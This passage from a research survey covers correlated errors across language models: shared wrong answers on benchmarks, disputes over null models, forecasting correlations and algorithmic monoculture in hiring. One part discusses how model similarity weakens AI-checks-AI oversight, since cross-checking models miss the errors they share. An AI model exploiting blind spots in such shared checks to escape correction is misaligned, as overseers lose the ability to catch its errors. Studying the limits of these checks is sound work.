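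Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Using different programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even the most reliable pair of models reached only 97%, slightly below the best single model's 98%.

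Nogueira and colleagues' prediction for independent failures assumes that all tests of the same type are equally difficult. Differences in difficulty could produce some of the extra joint failures, as Eckhardt and Lee's theorem implies. Researchers dispute how to account for question difficulty in other language-model results too. But joint failures make a vote less reliable to the same degree whether or not difficulty explains them.

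The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored where the values were. Comparing the programs could reveal many of their errors even though most shared this fault. In another problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none.

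## Shared wrong answers across hundreds of language models

Public leaderboards put the same exam questions to many language models and often publish every answer, so researchers can see where hundreds of models fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two leaderboards to test whether models from competing companies make different mistakes. One belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and most of its questions have ten options. The other, Stanford University's Helm, includes many proprietary models and uses four-option questions. Both draw on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on subjects from law to astronomy.

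Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
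| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the language-only version of the other's family, chose the same option on 97% of the questions both got wrong. More surprisingly, a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two.

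Comparing two models can also expose errors that only one of them makes, so the share it misses should be measured over all questions that at least one model gets wrong. On both leaderboards, two average models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of these questions, so comparing them would expose a problem on the other 76%. For two Helm models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression estimate of the share missed is 32%.

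### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models share the most wrong answers. The table gives the predicted rate at which two average models choose the same wrong answer, and the change in percentage points for other pairs. The last row combines the separate effects of each model's accuracy with the additional effect of both being accurate.

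| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two average models from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Models of similar size also shared more errors. Together, these features explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. The link with accuracy is the most troubling for cross-checks, because people usually want to check one good model with another. On Helm, this link is much larger than the benefit of choosing a model from a different company. The total number of shared errors can still fall as accuracy rises, even as they make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

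### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that uses all the questions. Raw agreement is misleading here because it can make more accurate models look more alike even when their errors are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree in being right or wrong on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy agree in this way on only 50%.

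An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. But this measure treats two models as identical if both are always wrong, even if they never give the same wrong answer. It also ignores confidence, so a model that gives two options 49% and 51% counts as the opposite of one that gives them 51% and 49%.

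Goel and colleagues keep the formula and change both of its ingredients. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option and add up these products over all the options. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, and its average over the questions is the observed agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to correct answers, the expected agreement is

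p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers chance agreement on a wrong one, assuming that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With four options and p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. The final measure can range from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would.

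Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They then compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that a company's successive versions of one model would not inflate the result. On both test collections, similarity rose strongly with accuracy, including within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If it continues, agreement between models will become less informative while their remaining mistakes become harder for people to find.

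### Whether difficult questions explain the agreement

These results depend on a null model, an assumption about how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Goel and colleagues assume much the same and also use only each model's overall accuracy. On real exams, some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the results depend on leaving out these differences. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the study of 349 models.

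Suppose half the questions on a yes/no exam are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones right, and within each half their errors are independent. Both have 75% accuracy overall, so a null model based on accuracy alone predicts that they will give the same answer on 62.5% of questions. They give the same answer on 70.5%, because both usually get the easy questions right. The accuracy-adjusted measure is then 0.21, even though the models' errors are related only through the difficulty of the questions. Eckhardt and Lee had described this effect for computer programs.

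Jo and colleagues account for difficulty with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives the probability that model j is right on item i as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. The researchers fitted this formula to the answers, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and checked whether the differences still correlated between models.

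Their first experiment used the same two leaderboards, with 72 models from Helm and 451 from Hugging Face. When they gave every item the same difficulty, the leftover correlations were strongly positive, as with the earlier measures. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. On this evidence alone, the Helm models might have no excess agreement.

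Jo and colleagues treat every answer option as a separate item, which affects how to read this result. A model is scored as right about a wrong option if it doesn't choose it, so a wrong option that nearly every model chooses counts as a difficult item. The null model then attributes that shared choice to the item's difficulty, even though shared errors of this kind are what make a cross-check fail.

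### Similar models can hide their similarity

The second experiment shows why accounting for difficulty does not reliably distinguish shared misconceptions from hard questions. Nobody knows the difficulty of a question in advance, so the researchers estimate it from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a misconception, the questions it affects will look hard.

Jo and colleagues tested this with models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They began with 40 random forests, each of which combines many decision trees. The forests should make similar mistakes because they learn in the same way. But when the researchers analysed the forests alone, they found no clear excess correlation, and many items appeared either very easy or very hard. They then added two logistic regressions, 15 neural networks and 25 artificial models that succeeded at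 random. Some of these models succeeded where the forests failed, so the difficulty estimates became less extreme and the forests' shared errors became visible. The same happened with OpenAI's models on Helm when the researchers added models from other companies.

A theorem in the paper shows that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes all the models independent. This can be shown by giving each question a hidden property that lists which models will answer it correctly. Once this property is known, every result is certain, so one model's result adds no information about another's. For m models, there are at most 2ᵐ such lists. A null model of this kind fits the results perfectly without explaining them. Less extreme versions also reduce the leftover correlations, which approached zero on both leaderboards when Jo and colleagues allowed models to have several kinds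 of ability.

Researchers therefore cannot choose the null model from the data alone. They have to decide which shared causes they regard as ordinary and which as part of the problem, then check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices. Jo and colleagues did this by allowing for two kinds of ability. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that matched who had built them and how, rather than differences between subjects such as mathematics and reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models. The Helm models differed only in overall ability, which could mean that their errors are independent or that the models are all too similar to tell.

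Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. This does not contradict the later result, because the main experiments of Jo and colleagues concern the amount of excess agreement, which could shrink for all models while still rising with capability.

Some evidence suggests that shared wrong answers depend partly on which models are compared, not only on the question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares 38 models on ten test collections. It judges shared errors against a chance level based on how often other models' wrong answers to each question coincide. It measures diversity by compressing two models' responses to unrelated writing tasks together; responses that compress well together share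 more structure. Pairs whose responses shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten collections, although the link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. Majority votes among five models chosen by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

### What the dispute means for a cross-check

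Someone who relies on two models agreeing will miss the errors they share, whether those errors come from hard questions or from the models' training. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 10.25% of the exam, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent across the whole exam. They agree on 70.5% of questions, so about 15% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

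*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for what such a person needs to know. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the ordinary correlation between these errors, then both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This correlation reflects everything the models share, including the difficulty of the items. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, so the weaker model rejects 90% of the false claims that the better model accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept about 3.1%, and the weaker model rejects only 38% of the false claims that the better model accepts.

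The formula also shows why changing the model family may help less than expected. The same paper uses probes to read the internal activity of 15 open models from five families. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A partner from another family can make more errors, which cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

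Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. The researchers asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After adjusting for the models' general tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It cannot catch models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

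The dispute over why models share errors matters for choosing a remedy. If two models fail because a question is hard for any reasoner, a third company's model will probably fail too, and the user needs a stronger model or a better source of evidence. If they fail because they learned from the same material, a model with different training could expose the error. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using results from similar models.

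*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences in a text models and readers consider important. It reports that agreement between two models is several times as high as agreement between a model and a reader, and that none of its 18 model configurations matches readers' choices better than another reader does. The task has no answer key, so the models are not necessarily wrong, but the result shows that several models can agree closely on a question where people differ. Agreement among models therefore calls for caution in tasks that depend on human judgment.

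### Newer models and other kinds of question

The leaderboards in these studies mostly contain models from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 models in Chen's study, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still fail together. They all failed on the same 7.9% of programming problems. When they had to write their own answers to graduate-level science questions from GPQA, they were all wrong on the same 12.7%. The multiple-choice version of those questions produced far fewer joint failures, probably because at least one of many models will pick the right letter by luck. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often no model can answer correctly without guessing.

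Chen also found that pairs of models from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs. Among 15 models, the average error correlation on a mix of easier tests was 0.53 for same-company pairs and 0.46 for the rest. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Some pairs are more alike than others. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests five models on 500 everyday calculations, reports correlations of only about 0.38 to 0.54 between the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and those of most other models.

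Multiple-choice formats can also create agreement unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) searched the results of 24 models for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions. Most of it came from one small model, and only a marginal pattern remained when models got credit only for questions they answered correctly in every order. Studies that count identical wrong letters may therefore include some errors that would disappear if each model saw the options in a different order.

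Agreement among one model's repeated answers is no safer a guide to correctness than agreement across models. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 students drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in 62% of cases, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. In a small exploratory comparison, Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict.

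### Where the shared errors come from

Shared training text is the most obvious cause, since all the large developers use text from the web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares what four model families produce when asked about the features of 300 writing systems. All four depart from the real frequencies of these features in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The paper attributes this to their shared web text, which is plausible, but the models also have similar designs and training methods, and the comparison does not separate these causes. Changing the design alone may not be enough, since Goel and colleagues found preliminary signs that models with an alternative architecture, Mamba, are not much more diverse.

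Some developers also train their models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) looks for signs of this by pressing models to reveal an inconsistent identity and by comparing their responses with those of other models. It reports strong signs in most of the models tested, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. If a model inherits mistakes from the one it was distilled from, comparing the two will not expose them. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, does not rule out distillation as a cause of shared errors, because a company can train on a competitor's outputs.

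*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that even leading models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended requests, so learning from several models at once may provide little more variety than learning from one. Neither paper measures how much of the correlation between models' errors comes from copying.

The best experimental evidence concerns preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that people or other models rated more highly. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared the same model before and after this step. They asked each version 50 questions about common misconceptions several times and measured how strongly errors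 correlated between runs.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The Princeton model was only 54% accurate before DPO, which is close to guessing, and random guesses have a low correlation. The Tulu results are more convincing, but they show only that preference training makes repeated runs of one model more uniform, not that it makes different companies' models more alike. Testing that would require comparing several model families before and after the training. The stronger trend that Goel and colleagues saw among instruction-following models suggests that the training does have this effect, but *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* reports more traces of copying in models without such training.

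In the same study, runs of one model had an average error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for models from four different families. Begin and colleagues also had copies of one Llama model trade in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares that pay out if an answer is correct and the price serves as a probability. Ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and 40 copies did no better than one. By the formula for effective votes, ten copies amounted to about 1.4 effective votes. Assigning the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without an evident loss of accuracy.

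### Forecasts of real events

Exam questions and their answers may appear in training data, so models can share errors because they memorised the same faulty source. Models can't have memorised the outcomes of events that happen after their training. Two studies from 2026 measure error correlations on real events, though neither completely rules out memorisation.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs, with an average of 0.77. Three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes,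 by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The events took place between 2019 and 2025, and Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025, so the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models gave correct, near-certain forecasts. The average correlation without these questions was 0.78, so obvious memorisation does not explain the correlation. Weaker memorisation could still have influenced the remaining forecasts.

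A more basic problem is that this kind of correlation partly measures luck. If two people forecast a series of coin tosses and always give heads a 50% chance, both are off by +0.5 on every tail and −0.5 on every head. Their errors correlate perfectly, although no one could have forecast better. The 0.77 correlation therefore reflects both shared misjudgments and events that were hard to predict. Shared misjudgment was probably substantial, because the Metaculus community had a much lower average squared error, 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models (always saying 50% would give 0.25).

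The same problem affects *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which tested four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 3,000 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024 and 0.62 for events after June 2025. Most of the increase came from the Claude models, which, according to the paper, converged on the same cautious forecasts. When models have little information about an event and all forecast a probability close to how often such events usually happen, the outcome alone determines how wrong they are, so their errors rise and fall together.

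The later events were certainly new to the Qwen models, whose training data ended in 2023. But the paper lists training cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the Claude models, so their training data could include some of the outcomes. The study also covers models from only two companies. It mainly shows that a high correlation persists when fewer outcomes could have been memorised, which agrees with the forecasting tournament that Aitchison and colleagues analysed.

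AI forecasts have less in common with market prices. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the absolute errors of ten AI forecasters and those of prediction markets. Its results also show that when Claude and the market disagreed, which forecast was better depended on how close the market price was to even odds. When Claude's forecast differed from the market's by more than 20 percentage points on events priced as toss-ups, Claude did better in 81% of 68 cases. On events that market prices suggested were easy to predict, Claude did better in only 20% of 81 cases.

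Newer models are more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that leading models had about the same squared error as the market on 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sports. That narrows the gap Spiro found between older models' forecasts and human forecasts, but greater accuracy does not make the remaining errors independent.

### Whether AI errors pass to human forecasters

If people adopt AI forecasts, human judgment may stop being an independent check on AI. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Community forecasts moved towards the AI models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved towards the truth as news arrived, and the models' answers were often close to it. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no significant influence of the AI forecasts (p = 0.36).

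This is weak evidence that no influence exists. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It used the first community forecast after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long, and compared it with answers from models that did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and may be less inclined than most people to copy an AI.

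People may also influence models, which learn from what people write. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas and found a correlation of 0.87 between humans and models on questions settled before ChatGPT's release. Both overestimated the chance of a yes answer on technology questions by 25 percentage points. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only 60 of these and the change was not statistically significant. Five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion. If the early pattern is real, people and models can share errors even when nobody consults an AI, because the models learned them from the same public discussion that shaped the forecasters' views.

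## Employers that screen applicants with the same or similar models

Many employers buy software from the same few companies to sort job applications. If the software underrates an applicant, every employer that relies on it makes the same mistake. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers use the same model or models with shared components. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) began the formal study of the problem and showed that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall even if it is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces.

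### How two firms can lose by adopting a better algorithm

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows how much. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human reviewer or with an algorithm. The reviewers' rankings are independent of each other, while the algorithm gives the same ranking to both firms. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

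Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are worth nothing to either firm. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of identifying her, and the algorithm has a 70% chance. For simplicity, assume that no firm using the algorithm hires her if it fails to identify her. If both firms use reviewers, the first to choose has a 50% chance of hiring her and the second has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5). Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each has a 37.5% chance overall. The table shows the same calculation for the other cases.

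| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reviewer | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Algorithm | Reviewer | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. If the rival uses a reviewer, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring the candidate from 37.5% to 52.5%, and if the rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 32.5% to 35%. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it had when both used reviewers. Their chances fall because the shared algorithm overlooks the candidate 30% of the time, while two independent reviewers both overlook her only 25% of the time.

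Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however accurate the reviewers are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings have different candidates at the top, the top candidate in each must be better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking. The firm that hires second then does better with its own independent ranking than with the next candidate in its rival's ranking. Second, a firm must benefit from having a less accurate rival, which is more likely to leave good candidates available. Some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions, but in another, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

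The loss may be small. In one of their examples with two firms, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They warn that firms might have trouble noticing such effects. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms, when every firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of reviewers and algorithms would achieve. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A systematically biased algorithm could violate the second assumption, and without that assumption there is no limit on the loss.

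### People whom every system fails

If every firm overlooks the same good candidate, each firm can hire someone else, but the candidate has no job. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term outcome homogenisation for this kind of effect, where the same people get bad results from every system they deal with. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the failures were independent.

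*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If they all reject the same two, 20% of the candidates have no offer. Independent errors would leave an expected 0.2³, or 0.8%, without one. The measure is the observed share divided by this expected share, so it is 25. If each company rejects a different two, everyone has an offer and the measure is 0, although each company is as accurate as before.

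Bommasani and colleagues expected homogenisation to rise when systems share components. They trained models on German credit records and US census data, using either the same people's records for every model or a separate random sample for each. Sharing records generally increased homogenisation even though the error rates hardly changed. But models that identified jewellery in photographs of celebrities were less homogeneous when built on the same foundation model, CLIP, than when trained only on those photographs. CLIP had learned from far more varied images, which may have kept the models from picking up quirks of the smaller dataset. In all these tests, the models predicted different things about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance, so the results are only indirect evidence about employers who judge the same application.

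Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that customers were already using, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They analysed the answers of three competing systems on each of 11 datasets, five of which are shown in the table. The last column is the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Task and dataset | Error of the best system | All three wrong | Expected if errors were independent |
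|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces, RAFDB | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Emotions in faces, FER+ | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Spoken commands, DIGIT | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Positive or negative reviews, YELP | 4.3% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Positive or negative reviews, WAIMAI | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

On many of the datasets, when the best system was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time. Reviews in WAIMAI have only two possible labels, so when all three systems are wrong, they agree. Comparing them would miss 59% of the best system's errors on that dataset.

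Difficult inputs cause some of these joint failures. But to explain the results by difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of the inputs were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. All three systems also failed on some faces for which nearly all human annotators agreed on the emotion.

Improving one system did little to help the people whom all three failed. On average, 27% of the errors that a system could have corrected from one year to the next were on inputs that both competitors also got wrong, but only 10% of the errors it did correct were on such inputs. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system became more accurate on WAIMAI and corrected 78 errors that all three systems had shared. It also made 78 new errors on reviews that the other two already got wrong, so the number of joint failures did not change.

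Human experts can also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions and found that the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. However, the models' joint failures varied with skin colour. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin colour.

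### Rejections by many employers

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position recommends or rejects them. Most of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Some employers use the same model, so an applicant it rejects at one of them will also be rejected at the others.

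Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is more than chance would predict. When the researchers ran every model on every applicant, each applicant got at least one recommendation, but people do not apply everywhere. In a simulation, applicants had to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

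Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. The rate of rejection by every firm was very close to what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the pattern at pymetrics is not typical of hiring, but the comparison is imperfect because such experiments use invented applicants, who probably differ less in quality than real ones. Some of the correlation at pymetrics may reflect real differences between applicants, and the study did not test whether the games predict how well people do their jobs, so the data don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

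Employers could try to avoid the problem by using language models from different companies. Kim and colleagues, who had found that models often choose the same wrong answers on exams, tested this by having 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs, or 1,800 résumé-job pairs. They rated 450 of the pairs themselves and compared the models' ratings with theirs. For two average models from different companies, the errors had a predicted correlation of about 0.65. The predicted correlation was only about 0.02 higher for models from the same company, and the difference was not statistically significant.

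They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. In five versions of this market, the firms used:

- the same model
- random models from one company
- recent models from different companies
- random models from the whole set of 20
- random rankings, with no model at all

If 20 firms each rank applicants independently at random and interview the top quarter, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) should get no interview. If all the firms use the same model, they interview the same quarter, and the other 75% get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with five or six independent firms. Somewhat more applicants were left out when the firms used recent models or models from one company. Using different models therefore helps a great deal, but far less than independent decisions would. Some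 of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

These simulations count interviews, and many firms can interview the same person, but each person can take only one job. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, therefore study a market with a fixed number of places. If 1,000 people apply for 500 places and the firms fill them all, 500 people go without a place whether or not the firms share an algorithm, but sharing one changes which people those are.

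In the model, firms value the same qualities but see only a noisy score for each applicant, and applicants differ at random in which firms they prefer. Each firm makes offers to everyone above a minimum score, set so that all places fill. If the firms share one score, an applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. If the firms score independently, applicants need only one high score to get a job, so the minimum has to be higher, and some of the people hired don't get their first choice.

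Firms are better at finding the strongest applicants when they use independent scores than when they share one. As the number of firms grows, an applicant's best independent score becomes a reliable guide to their true value, even if each score is very noisy. This holds if extremely large errors are rare enough, as they are when errors are normally distributed. Almost all the strongest applicants then get a job, whereas one error in a shared score can shut a strong applicant out of every firm. Strong applicants may therefore prefer independent scores if they care most about getting some job.

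Monoculture also reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many places, because extra applications improve the chance of an offer only if firms don't all use the same score. Kim and colleagues found that in their simulated market, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. They also confirmed that a single shared model gave applicants jobs they preferred but was the worst of the model-based options for firms. Firms did best with recent models from different companies, even though these had more correlated errors than a random mix, so accuracy mattered more than diversity in this case.

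Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that, contrary to a common objection, monoculture does not exclude more people, because the number of jobs is fixed. They also doubt that it is more likely to exclude a whole social group. If each available algorithm ranks some group last, using one algorithm guarantees that a group is shut out, while using several may not. If no algorithm does this, a single one cannot shut out a whole group, but the combined choices of several still could. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from one algorithm. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a leading critic of monoculture, puts more weight on whether a person gets considered. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is usually worth little unless it changes who gets the job.

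They accept a different objection, that monoculture loses the benefit of combining independent judgements and gives unfamiliar kinds of candidates too few chances. A single algorithm that combined many different ones could avoid this loss, but they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

The argument about fixed numbers applies to jobs and university places, but not to medical diagnoses or speech recognition, where one person's correct result doesn't prevent another person from getting one. In those cases, when models make errors on the same people, more people get no correct result from any model.

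### Training several models on one dataset

Employers that want different models may still have to share data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a learning method can use one dataset to produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. As with deep ensembles, retraining with a new random seed may correct errors that depend on the seed, but not those that come from the data.

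The main result requires a method that is "pointwise replicable". This means that if people keep the seed fixed and train on two separate random datasets, the two models give the same answer about any particular person with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. The method must also be reasonably accurate for the person in question. Let q be its chance of getting that person wrong in a single run, and suppose q is below one half. The proof then has three steps:

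1. At most a share 2q of the seeds give the wrong answer on most datasets.
2. On all but a share √ρ of datasets, at most a share √ρ of the seeds depart from their usual answer.
3. On such a dataset, a new seed is therefore wrong with a probability of at most 2q + √ρ, and k independent seeds are all wrong with a probability of at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, then on at least 90% of datasets, the probability that five models all fail the person is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Requiring the same answer across datasets creates diversity because it makes errors depend mainly on the seed, which is different for each model.

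Training models with different random seeds cannot add information that their shared dataset lacks. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that looks different from the others. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's members. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1% takes about 4,600 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to keep the chance of joint failure below γ.

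Replicable methods also need a lot of data, so when only a few models are needed, training each one on separate data is usually more efficient. Building them on a shared pretrained model can make their errors correlated again. If the shared model makes a person hard to judge, all the models built on it are more likely to misclassify that person, much as difficult inputs made independently written programs fail together. These results are mathematical and cover yes/no decisions with a fixed correct answer, whereas in hiring people may disagree about the correct answer.

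### Mistakes that leave no evidence

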